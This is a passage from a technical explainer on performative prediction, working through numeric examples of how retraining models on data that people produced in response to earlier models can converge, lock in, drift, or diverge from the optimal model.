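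An independent signal doesn't necessarily prevent this. If people produce 0.4 + 2·tanh(m), the loop has resting points at 91 and 21 percent, with a tipping point at 39 percent. A first model that copied people's independent view would start at 60 percent and end at 91. But a first model below 39 percent would lead to the lower resting point, where most people write "no" even though most would write "yes" without a model. A single release could also move the loop between resting points. If the loop had settled at 91 percent and the developer deployed one model at 30 percent, retraining would take it to 21.

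Lock-in is harder to notice than runaway drift. In runaway drift, successive models keep changing, so a developer can see the problem by comparing them. In lock-in, successive models soon stop changing, as they do in a loop with a single resting point. To distinguish lock-in from that case, the developer would have to try a very different first model on a separate population. Lock-in is possible only when the loop is not a contraction. It can also arise when a developer trains on users' choices between outputs, which a later section covers.

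If people overreact against the model, but only up to a limit, retraining cycles permanently. With the response −2·tanh(m), the models approach a cycle that alternates between 87 and 13 percent. This resembles the threshold example, except that the response has no jump and there is a stable model at zero.

### Neural networks

Even a very small neural network can violate the condition that the loss is convex in the weights. Suppose a network predicts the product of its two weights, w₁ × w₂, and the correct answer is always 1. With squared loss, weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the prediction is 0 and the loss is 1. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

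The condition can be relaxed to apply to the average loss instead of the loss on each piece of data. *Partially Performative Prediction* notes that the proofs need convexity and smoothness in the parameters only on average, for every data distribution that can arise. In its example, a feature x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is (θ − y)²/2 − xθ². The curvature is −1 when x is 1, so the loss is not convex there, but it is 3 when x is −1. The average curvature is 1, which satisfies the relaxed condition.

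In ordinary linear regression, the average loss can be strongly convex even when the loss on a single record is not. If a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, many pairs of weights give the same prediction for one record, so the loss on that record is flat in one direction. The average over varied records curves in every direction. Averaging doesn't help with the two-weight network, because its average loss still has two separate minima and a strongly convex loss can have only one.

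Mofakhami and colleagues get around the problem by considering the model's predictions instead of its weights. In the two-weight network, the loss as a function of the prediction f is (f − 1)²/2, an ordinary parabola. The approach assumes that:

- the loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction;
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is never larger than M;
- the average squared gap between two models' predictions, measured on data from before any deployment, is at most C times the gap on data produced under any deployed model; and
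- the data distribution changes by at most ε per unit of average squared change in the predictions, as measured by the χ² divergence.

If the models' possible predictions form a convex set, so that the average of any two prediction rules is also available, each retraining multiplies the distance between predictions by at most

√(Cε) × M/γ

When this quantity is below one, the predictions converge, although the weights behind them may still differ. The prediction rules that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't form such a convex set. For squared loss, a second result covers networks that can approximate the ideal prediction rule with an error of at most κ. If 2√(Cε) × M/γ is below one, it guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the stable prediction rule, with a size proportional to κ.

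The χ² divergence makes these conditions strict. For two distributions p and p′, it is the sum (or integral) of (p′ − p)²/p. If the share of people answering "yes" rises from 60 to 65 percent, the divergence is about 0.01. If a statement goes from one in 10,000 answers to one in 100, its share rises by about one percentage point, but the divergence is 0.98. If people start writing something that previously had a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. A chatbot that introduces a new phrase could therefore violate the condition immediately.

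The limit on the gradient is also a problem for cross-entropy loss. If the model's probabilities on a yes-or-no question stay between 0.001 and 0.999, the loss as a function of the probability has γ of about 1, but its gradient can reach 1,000. The first result would then require Cε to be below one millionth.

Using the earth mover's distance instead would permit new phrases, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that the guarantee would fail for any ε. In their counterexample, a model with a parameter u between 1 and 3 predicts u × x/ε for an input x. Deploying it moves every input to x = ε × u. A new model with parameter u′ then predicts u′ × u on those inputs, and the loss is lowest when this product is 3.75. Retraining therefore replaces u with 3.75/u, so if u starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5. When ε is small, the inputs hardly move, but the predictions are so sensitive to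 them that the cycle continues.

Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theory in a variant of the credit simulation. A bank uses a two-layer network with six hidden units to predict each applicant's risk f, between 0 and 1 − δ, and rejects the applicant with probability f + δ. Rejected applicants replace their easily altered features with those of another applicant chosen at random. Feedback is weak when δ is large, since at δ = 0.9, for example, the bank rejects at least 90 percent of applicants whatever the model predicts. The theory guarantees approximate convergence when δ is above about 0.67, and retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9. As in the earlier simulation, the researchers chose a response rule that satisfies their conditions.

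The theory also assumes that the developer finds the best possible network in every round. Li and Wai (2024) criticise this assumption in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, because training a network means minimising a non-convex function, and gradient descent may not find the minimum. They analyse a developer who takes gradient steps on data from the deployed model, and they do not require convexity. They do require the loss to be smooth. Depending on how they measure the shift in the data, the loss must also either change at a limited rate as the data change or stay within fixed bounds.

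The method approaches a point called a stationary performatively stable solution, where the average gradient on the data that the model produces is zero or close to it. Further small training steps would therefore leave the model roughly where it is. Retraining from scratch might still find a much better fit, because a zero gradient can occur at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The result has no threshold for ε, but a larger ε allows a larger remaining gradient. If the developer redeploys after every step, the upper bound on the squared gradient is proportional to ε. Taking more steps between deployments lowers this bound.

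### Training on data from several past models

The discussion so far has assumed that each new model learns only from data produced under the previous one. A web crawl instead mixes text that people wrote under many earlier models. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such a mixture makes retraining more stable.

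Without further assumptions, εβ/γ is provably the best possible contraction factor for ordinary retraining. The prediction-based result can be improved by measuring differences between predictions on the data that a deployed model produces. This removes C from the contraction factor and leaves √ε × M/γ, which is also provably tight.

Training on an equal mixture of data from the last two models can converge under a weaker condition. In the prediction-based setting with C close to 1, Khorsandi and colleagues prove convergence for √ε × M/γ up to 2/√3, or about 1.155, instead of 1. The mixture does not change which models are stable. But under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, some problems have a contraction factor of at least εβ/(2γ) no matter how the developer weights the past datasets, which limits how much past data can help.

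The running example shows which failures a mixture can fix. With squared loss, training equally on the last two datasets gives

mₜ₊₁ = s + b × (mₜ + mₜ₋₁)/2

With averaging, retraining converges whenever b is between −2 and 1. When b = −1.2, the stance no longer alternates by growing amounts. It goes through 60, 48, 55, 58, 52 and 54 percent and settles at 55. Averaging works here because the two models err in opposite directions. When b = 1.2, both models err in the same direction, so the stance still fails to converge, though it reaches 93 percent after five retrainings instead of 98. The 1.155 limit doesn't apply to b, because the running example doesn't satisfy the prediction-based conditions.

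Training on a longer history slows the runaway further. If the developer trains equally on data from every model deployed so far, the share of "yes" is 84 percent after five retrainings and takes about 60 to reach 98 percent. At two releases a year, five retrainings take two and a half years and 60 take 30, but the stance still has no limit.

Khorsandi and colleagues also ran the credit simulation with mixtures of different numbers of recent datasets. They measured how much each model's loss changed when people responded to it. Using the last two datasets instead of one cut this change by nearly half, particularly in the early rounds. Using more than two helped further, but with diminishing returns, and the resources required grew in proportion to the amount of data. Their theory gives the best guarantee for two datasets, so it doesn't yet explain why using more helps.

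### Stable mixtures of models

Even if a stable model exists, a developer may be unable to find it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete almost as soon as εβ/γ exceeds one. For an error tolerance of 0.001, the result applies at a ratio of about 1.07. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

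The problem is hard even with squared loss and a linear response, because there are many parameters with limits on their values. Without the limits, a developer who knew the response could solve a set of linear equations, as we did for s/(1 − b).

Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by settling for a weaker kind of stability, and their theorem makes no assumptions at all about how people respond. It uses algorithms from online learning, where a learner repeatedly picks a model and then sees new data. The learner's regret is the total loss of the models she picked minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero. If a developer uses such an algorithm for T rounds and then chooses one of the T deployed models at random, with equal probability, the random choice is stable in the following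 sense:

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + regret/T, for every fixed model θ′

Here E is an average over the random choice of θ and the data z that people produce under that θ. The result is a performatively stable mixture, meaning that if the developer pools the data from all the models in the mixture, no single replacement would have fitted the pool much better than the models fitted their own data.

The guarantee doesn't apply to each model separately or imply that the data settle down. In the threshold example, if the developer trains each new model on all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones, then with squared loss each model is the average of those outcomes. The sequence of models is 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The models approach 1/2, but the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1. Half the pooled outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best single model is 1/2.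 After 1,000 rounds, the average loss of the deployed models is only 0.003 above that of the best single model. Even then, retraining only on the latest outcomes would move the model straight to 0 or 1.

A stable mixture may also contain extreme models. In the loop with b = 1.2 and stances capped at 2, training on the whole history produces a mixture almost entirely of models at the cap. This mixture is stable because no permitted model fits better, even though 94 percent of people's answers are "yes".

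For strongly convex losses, training on the whole history is a no-regret algorithm, and regret/T falls roughly as log(T)/T. For losses that are only convex, gradient descent gives a slower rate of 1/√T. If εβ/γ is at most one, the developer may be able to replace the mixture with a single model. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo define a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture and prove that, under this condition, averaging the parameters of its models gives a stable model.

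The result on online algorithms also covers several developers who influence the same people, as the makers of competing chatbots do. An earlier theorem for this situation required the sum of the developers' squared εβ/γ ratios to be below one. Four developers with a ratio of 0.5 each would fail this condition, although each would meet it alone. If all the developers use no-regret algorithms, their joint history of deployments is a stable mixture, regardless of how many developers there are. No developer could have done much better on average by switching to a single fixed model, given the data that arose.

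Although Farina and Perdomo drop the assumptions about people, their guarantees for specific algorithms still need a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Their paper on minimal deployments shows that this requirement matters with a counterexample. The loss is 1 − (z − θ)², where z is the data and θ is the model, a number between 0 and 1, so a model does better the further it is from the data. If people copy the model exactly, then z = θ and every deployed model has a loss of 1. But for any mixture of models, either the fixed model 0 or the fixed model 1 would have an average loss of at most 3/4 on the pooled data. This is at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's loss, so no mixture is even approximately stable.

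## Stable models and optimal models

At best, retraining leads to a stable model. A developer might instead want the model with the lowest loss once people have responded to it. These are usually different models, and neither is necessarily good for the people who use it.

### Two definitions

Perdomo and colleagues define both kinds of model with one quantity, the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, φ) = the average of ℓ(z; φ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

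DPR(θ, φ) is the loss of model φ on data from D(θ), the distribution that results when people respond to model θ. A model θ is performatively stable if no φ has a lower loss than θ on data from D(θ). The performative risk of θ is its own loss on that data, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk.

Stable and optimal models coincide if the model has no effect on the data. A stable model is also optimal if it predicts perfectly, as the pollster's forecast of 50 percent does in the underdog election, because no model can have a loss below zero.

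An optimal model need not be stable. The threshold example, where the outcome switches from 1 to 0 once θ reaches 1/2, has no stable model but does have an optimal one. The squared loss after deployment is (1 − θ)² below the threshold and θ² at or above it, so it is lowest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

### The biased coin

A stable model need not be optimal either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the model and on a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts a probability of 1/2 + θX that the outcome is 1, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the bias without feedback and ε is the strength of the feedback. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The two values of X are symmetric, so we only need to consider X = 1.

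At the stable model, the forecast equals the true probability. This requires θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, and both the forecast and the true probability are 75 percent.

The average squared loss has two parts. If the true probability is p, then p(1 − p) is the loss that remains even with a perfect forecast, and the squared difference between the forecast and p adds to it. The sum is

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

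which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. This optimal model forecasts 83.3 percent, although the true probability is only 76.7 percent. Its loss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. The forecast is less accurate, but it pushes the likelier outcome from 75 to 76.7 percent, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

The table gives the loss of three models on the data that the stable and optimal models produce.

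| Deployed model | Loss of θ = 0.25 | Loss of θ = 0.267 | Loss of θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1875 | 0.1878 | 0.1944 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.1792 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

No model does better than the stable model on the data that the stable model produces. The optimal model can be beaten on its own data by θ = 0.267, so a developer who started with the optimal model and retrained would replace it with θ = 0.267. Further retraining would lead to the stable model, θ = 0.25.

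### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between a stable model, θ_PS, and an optimal one, θ_PO. Suppose that the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit change in the data, and that the distribution map is ε-sensitive. Then

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2εL/γ

To see why, call the distance d. The stable model minimizes the loss on its own data, and the loss curves upward from that minimum, so the optimal model's loss on the same data is higher by at least (γ/2)d². But when each model is deployed, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's, so people's response to the optimal model must lower its loss by at least (γ/2)d². That response moves the data by at most εd, which changes the loss by at most Lεd. Therefore (γ/2)d² is at most Lεd, and so d is at most 2Lε/γ.

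For the coin, γ and L are both 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.083.

The bound is less useful for the running example with cross-entropy loss. The loss on a "yes" differs from the loss on a "no" by the size of the model's stance, so if the developer permits stances between −2 and 2, L is 2. With γ = 0.105 and ε = 0.125, as before, the bound is 4.8, but the permitted range is 4 wide, so the theorem does not rule anything out.

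The two models can in fact be very far apart in this example. With s = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the average loss falls as the model becomes more extreme:

| Model's stance | Model's share of "yes" | People's share of "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (stable) | 69% | 69% | 0.619 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 0.523 |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 0.351 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 97% | 0.196 |

The loss approaches zero as the stance grows, so there is no optimal model unless the developer limits the stance. If the limit is 2, the optimal model has a stance of 2. It overstates the share of "yes" by eight percentage points, but it has a lower loss than the stable model because near-unanimous answers are easy to predict. If people react against the model instead, with b = −0.5, the optimal stance is about 0.2, slightly closer to an even split than the stable stance of 0.27.

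With squared loss on each writer's stance, the stable and optimal models are the same. The example assumes that the model moves everyone's stance by the same amount, which leaves the spread of stances unchanged, so the developer gains nothing by moving people. Whether an optimal model pushes opinion to an extreme therefore depends on the loss as well as on how people respond.

### When the stable model is the worst one

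Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can be concave even when retraining converges. A concave function has its lowest values at the ends of the permitted range, so a stable model inside that range may be the worst choice.

The coin's performative risk becomes concave when ε exceeds 1/2, but retraining converges for any ε below 1. The difference comes from the term −2εθ² in the risk, which multiplies the forecast by its effect on the outcome. Changing θ changes both factors, so the feedback counts twice in the slope of the performative risk but only once in retraining, which holds the data fixed.

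In a variant of the coin example, the coin is fair without feedback (μ = 0), ε is 0.75, and θ ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so forecasts range from 0 to 100 percent. The only stable model always forecasts 50 percent. Its forecast matches the true probability, but its loss of 0.25 is the highest of any permitted model. If the developer instead deploys θ = 1/2, the model forecasts 100 percent, the predicted outcome occurs 87.5 percent of the time, and the loss is 0.125. The opposite forecast, θ = −1/2, gives the same loss.

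If a developer starts at θ = 1/2 and retrains repeatedly, her loss after deployment rises from 0.125 to 0.180, then 0.210, and eventually 0.25. Each retrained model fits the existing data better, but deploying it makes the outcomes harder to predict.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the gap in loss between a stable model and an optimal one can be arbitrarily large, even with a strongly convex loss. They also give a condition that rules this out. It requires "mixture dominance", meaning that any given model's loss is no higher on data produced by deploying a blend of two models than on data pooled from deploying each one. If the earlier assumptions also hold, the performative risk has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, so it is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining.

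For some kinds of response, including the running example with squared loss, the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is. When b = 1.2, retraining moves the model further from the resting point at −2, but that point is still the optimal model. A developer who knew how people respond could calculate it and deploy it directly.

### Searching for an optimal model

Ordinary training data show how well other models would predict people's current behaviour, but not how people would behave under those models. The gradient of the performative risk is the sum of the usual gradient on the current data and a term that reflects how the data would change with the model. Methods for finding an optimal model differ mainly in how they estimate the second term.

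In the first stage of Miller and colleagues' two-stage method, the developer deploys a series of randomly chosen models and fits a linear relationship between their parameters and the resulting data. She also collects data under a model with all parameters at zero, which in their setup has no influence on the data. In the second stage, she simulates the response to every other model and picks the one with the lowest loss, without further deployments.

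In the running example, two deployments would be enough to find s and b. Models at stances of 0 and 1 would lead people to produce 0.4 and 0.9, so s = 0.4 and b = 0.5. The calculation goes wrong if the response is not a straight line. With the response 2·tanh(m) from the previous section, a line through the results of the same two deployments would predict that a model at 2 leads people to produce 3.0, but they would actually produce 1.9. More data from the same two models would not correct the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner nevertheless cite a result by Lin and Zrnic that a somewhat wrong model of the response can be better than none when data are scarce.

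Random deployments also make little sense for a language model developer, because a network with random weights produces gibberish. She would have to vary something coarser, such as the model's stance on one topic, and use real users to test versions she believes are slanted.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which avoids deploying deliberately random models. The method starts with ordinary gradient steps and records how a summary of the data, such as its average, changes between deployments. It uses these changes to estimate the part of the slope that ordinary gradient steps miss. The developer must know the general form of the data distribution, for example that it is a mixture of bell curves with moving centres. The method also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't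 be used on all the weights of a language model.

Both methods work best when the performative risk is convex. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2022 method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that does not need convexity. It relies on the fact that a candidate model's loss after deployment can differ from its loss on the current data by at most Lε times its distance from the current model. In the original coin example, data from the stable model alone would rule out every θ above 0.65. The developer must know upper bounds on L and ε, and must still try models throughout the remaining region. Zhao considers this kind of global exploration infeasible in many applications.

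Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the search to policies, which choose a series of actions and collect rewards. Their algorithm estimates the slope by comparing the total rewards of slightly altered policies. It finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if a bonus for random behaviour is large enough relative to the environment's response. That policy is nearly optimal for the reward plus the bonus, not for the reward alone. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of possible situations grows, and for a chatbot each possible conversation history could count as a separate situation.

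*Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (Demirel, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more modest approach that works with existing neural networks. It leaves the pretrained network unchanged and adds a small adapter that predicts how common each class of data will be after the next deployment. If the adapter predicts that a class will be twice as common as in the original training data, it doubles the network's score for that class. The developer must know which summary of a model, such as its accuracy on each class, determines the shift in class frequencies, and must have data from several earlier deployments.

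The adapter reduced the loss after deployment in tests on images and text, and it helped identify which candidate models would perform badly after the shift. However, Demirel and colleagues simulated the shifts by choosing which examples to include, so the tests did not involve anyone changing their mind. The method also assumes that examples within a class stay the same. This assumption would fail if people changed their answers about car-free centres but not about other topics, because the "yes" answers would then contain more text about cars.

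The evidence that these searches improve results comes from simulations. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) compares ordinary training with direct minimization of the performative risk, using synthetic and real datasets with simulated responses. The two methods had similar accuracy when feedback was weak, but direct minimization outperformed ordinary training as feedback grew stronger.

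At ε = 0.0001 in the credit simulation, applicants hardly change their features, so the stable and optimal models should be almost identical. Miller and colleagues report a large advantage even at this setting and take it as evidence that stable models perform much worse than optimal ones. The difference more likely reflects how quickly the algorithms trained. The two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, while a generic search that perturbed the model and observed the loss had not fully converged after a million.

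### Learning and steering

A developer who replaces model φ with model θ can reduce her loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate as follows:

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they currently behave, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in loss when people respond to the new model, and making it more negative is steering. When the coin's developer moves from the stable model to the optimal one, the first term rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944 and the bracket contributes −0.0111. The new model predicts the coin's current behavior less well, so the entire improvement comes from steering.

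A developer can steer in this sense without intending to influence anyone. If she releases several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best results after users have responded, she is selecting for low performative risk. If some versions do well because they make users more predictable, she may choose one of them without knowing why it did well.

A developer's opportunity to steer depends on how much it can influence people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that a firm can cause by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions on the loss, this power limits how much the firm can gain by steering. In a simple economic model, two firms with interchangeable services have no performative power because users can switch. That result may not apply to chatbots, whose users can have saved conversations and habits that make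 switching harder.

Steering can also make learning harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a model trained on one group predicts a wider population when both groups react to the model. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A chatbot developer could face a mild version of this if regular users adopted the model's views and everyone else grew tired of them. The user data would then make the model look accurate just as it became less representative of the public.

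### Whether to prefer stability

Stability has the practical advantage that a developer can check it by retraining on current data and seeing whether the new model does better than the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality has no similar test, because current data don't show how people would respond to other models. Aiming for stability also avoids experiments done only to find out how easily people can be influenced. A flexible enough model makes accurate forecasts at a stable point, whereas the optimal model in the coin example predicts 83 percent when the true figure is 77.

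But accuracy at a stable point may mean very little. Perdomo gives examples in which predictions match the distribution of outcomes exactly but explain none of the variation, as when the stable model always predicts 50 percent for the fair coin. Miller and colleagues describe a completely self-fulfilling case in which every model is stable. The same happens in the running example if s = 0 and b = 1, because people then adopt whatever stance the model has, and retraining would confirm any model the developer released.

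A stable model can also match opinions that it has distorted. In the running example, 60 percent of people would write "yes" without a model, but 69 percent do under the stable model, as it predicts. To leave opinion at 60 percent, the developer would have to deploy an even-handed model with a stance of 0. That model is not optimal, because its loss of 0.693 is higher than the stable model's 0.619. It is also not stable, because the first retraining would replace it with a model with a stance of 0.4.

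Objections to optimality are usually objections to the loss function. Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts people, not what happens to them. A lender's loss function, for example, counts the money lost on a default but not the harm to the borrower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also cite work on people who alter their features to obtain a better decision. If a developer assumes that all of these people are perfectly rational, the resulting optimal rule places a larger burden on them than the optimal rules derived from a broad class of other assumptions about their behaviour.

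If the objective did measure what people need, steering them could be the purpose of the model. For example, schools that predict which students are at risk of dropping out hope to make those predictions wrong by giving the students extra help. Perdomo calls the influence of predictions on outcomes "a feature, not a bug". A school that judged its prediction system only by accuracy might prefer one that changed nothing. But it is much harder to define the right objective for a chatbot on a question such as car-free centres, where people disagree about which opinion is better.

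Forecasting outcomes separately for each possible action can sometimes remove the conflict between stability and optimality. For example, a bank can forecast an applicant's risk of default at each interest rate it might charge. Its choice of rate then affects the outcome but doesn't make the forecasts wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that such forecasts can be both stable and optimal under a suitable score, which measures the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities and gives no credit for making outcomes more predictable. This approach requires a record of the action by which the forecast affected the outcome. A bank has a record of the rate it charged, but a developer who crawls the web rarely knows which chatbot answers a writer had read.

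Fybish and Susnjak argue against applying either standard automatically when mistakes are serious, as in credit scoring or bail decisions. They recommend that people review and redesign such models instead of relying on routine retraining, even if the feedback is weak. A reviewer would need some measure of benefit other than the training loss, and probably some evidence of what people would have said or done without the model.

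## Slow changes of opinion and the timing of retraining

People may take months to adopt a chatbot's vocabulary or to change their minds about car-free city centres. The distribution map D(θ) leaves out this delay because it describes the data people produce once they have fully responded to a model. A developer who retrains before then collects data that still partly reflect earlier models and people's original views.

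The developer therefore has to choose how long to keep each model deployed. In the running example, this choice affects how quickly the loop converges, and sometimes whether it converges at all, but not the point it converges to. The choice can change that point if people deliberately try to influence the next model.

### Populations with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map:

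dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution of the data in round t, which depends on the previous round's data as well as on the deployed model. In one example, a fixed share of the population responds to the newest model in each round and everyone else behaves as before. If that share is a tenth, 10 percent of the data reflect a new model after one round, 19 percent after two and 65 percent after ten.

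A transition map is ε-jointly sensitive if

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε × W₁(d, d′) + ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

If the model does not change, the data settle into a distribution that depends only on that model when ε is below one, but may keep alternating between two distributions when ε is one or more.

Brown and colleagues look for a stable pair, which consists of a model and a distribution. The distribution no longer changes under the model, and the model is the best fit to the distribution. If the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable pair whenever

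ε < 1/(1 + β/γ)

Without memory, the condition was ε < γ/β. For squared loss, where β equals γ, the threshold falls from 1 to 1/2.

An example shows that the stricter threshold is necessary. Suppose all current outcomes equal y, and the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ. Retraining with squared loss sets the model θ equal to the latest y, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εθ. Each retraining then changes θ by 2ε times the previous change, so retraining converges only if ε is below one half.

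The threshold is lower because a weak response can accumulate. At ε = 0.6, raising θ by one raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first round. If the model stays in place, the outcome rises by another 0.36 in the second round and 0.216 in the third, and the total approaches 1.5. In general, the settled response can have a sensitivity of up to ε/(1 − ε). This bound is below the old threshold γ/β exactly when ε < 1/(1 + β/γ). A developer who waits for people to settle before each retraining therefore faces the same threshold as one who doesn't wait.

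Using one ε for the effects of both the old data and the model makes the condition too strict when opinion changes slowly. Suppose the new data depend on the old data with a sensitivity of at most a, and on the model with a sensitivity of at most c. The same reasoning shows that each retraining multiplies the distance between two data distributions by at most a + cβ/γ. If people move a tenth of the way toward 0.4 + 0.5 × m each month, a is 0.9 and c is 0.05. With squared loss the factor is 0.95, so monthly retraining converges. The condition of Brown and colleagues would not be met, because it requires both sensitivities to be below 0.5, and a is higher than that when each month's views closely resemble the previous month's.

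Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their guarantees as saying that ordinary retraining is sensible if people do not respond too strongly to the model or to the past.

Farina and Perdomo's result on stable mixtures does not need such a condition. It holds even when the data depend on the entire history of deployed models, as on a music platform whose past recommendations have shaped its listeners' taste. However, it compares the deployed models with a fixed alternative on the data that actually arose. If that alternative had been deployed from the start, a population with memory could have produced very different data.

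### Immediate and delayed retraining

In delayed retraining, the developer keeps each model deployed until the data have nearly settled. Brown and colleagues prove that immediate retraining comes within δ of the stable pair in a number of rounds proportional to log(1/δ). For delayed retraining, their bound is proportional to the square of log(1/δ), because greater accuracy requires both more retrainings and a longer wait before each one. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first bound by three and the second by nine.

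The proof for delayed retraining also requires ε/(1 − ε) to be below γ/(2β), half the limit for immediate retraining, because the data never settle completely. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that delay is slower in every case.

Brown and colleagues study the delay that arises when k equal groups in a population learn about new models at different speeds. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. A developer can retrain every round or wait k rounds for all the groups to catch up. If the response to a single model has a sensitivity ε below γ/β, both methods converge, and every k rounds the distance to the stable model shrinks to at most εβ/γ times its earlier value.

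The two schedules share that guarantee but differ in speed in the running example with squared loss, three groups and b = 0.5. Waiting three rounds and then retraining once halves the distance. Retraining every round multiplies the distance by about 0.72 each time in the long run, which reduces it to 37 percent after three rounds but takes three retrainings.

With only two groups, immediate retraining follows the same equation as training on the last two datasets (see the section on failures). Slow groups stabilize a loop in the same way as old data. With three groups, immediate retraining converges for any b between −3 and 1, whereas waiting for everyone to catch up before retraining converges only for b between −1 and 1.

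Brown and colleagues simulated the credit-scoring example with three such groups, each with a copy of the original loan applicants. They ran it for 300 rounds with ε at 1, 25 and 75, all far above the theoretical threshold. With ε at 1 and 25, delayed retraining converged after fewer retrainings than immediate retraining. But immediate retraining took fewer rounds at every setting they tried, so the better method depends on whether computing or time is scarcer.

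The bank's model became accurate long before it stopped changing, except at ε = 75, where accuracy rose much more slowly with delayed retraining. Brown and colleagues had also expected delayed retraining to be fairer, since it lets slower groups catch up. At ε = 25, over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest with immediate retraining and 2.09 percent more with delayed retraining. They did not consider this a clear advantage for either method.

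### Timing in the running example

Suppose that people's stance moves a fraction r of the way toward s + b × m in each period, and that the developer replaces the model every n periods. Each new model copies people's latest stance, so people and model agree at the moment of release. After n periods, people have closed all but a fraction q of the gap between that stance and their eventual response, where

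q = (1 − r)ⁿ

The next model's stance is therefore

mₜ₊₁ = q × mₜ + (1 − q) × (s + b × mₜ)

and each retraining multiplies the distance to the resting point by

q + (1 − q) × b

The resting point is s/(1 − b) for every retraining interval, because once the model's stance equals people's eventual response to it, nobody's opinion changes however long the model stays deployed. The earlier calculations assume that people respond fully, which is the case q = 0.

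Take a period to be a month and r to be 0.1, so that people need between six and seven months to move halfway toward their eventual response. This value is an assumption, like s and b. With s = 0.4, b = 0.5 and a first model at 0.4, the interval has the following effects:

| Months between retrainings | Factor per retraining | Factor per month | Retrainings to come within 0.01 | Months to come within 0.01 |
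|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 72 | 72 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.956 | 14 | 84 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.964 | 9 | 108 |
| 24 | 0.54 | 0.975 | 6 | 144 |

Yearly retraining takes three years longer to converge than monthly retraining but needs only an eighth as many retrainings. Waiting more than two years between retrainings doesn't reduce the number further, because a developer would need six even if people had time to respond fully to each model. Monthly retraining is faster because people always respond to an up-to-date model. Under yearly retraining, they spend the later months of each year adjusting to a model that lags behind their own opinion.

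When b = 1.2, retraining less often slows the runaway for the same reason. With monthly retraining, the distance from the resting point grows by 2 percent a month, and the share of "yes" reaches 99.7 percent after five years. With yearly retraining, the distance grows by 1.1 percent a month, and the share reaches 94 percent. The drift continues at any retraining interval, because q + (1 − q) × b is above one whenever b is. If the developer never retrained, people would settle at 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, or 71 percent "yes".

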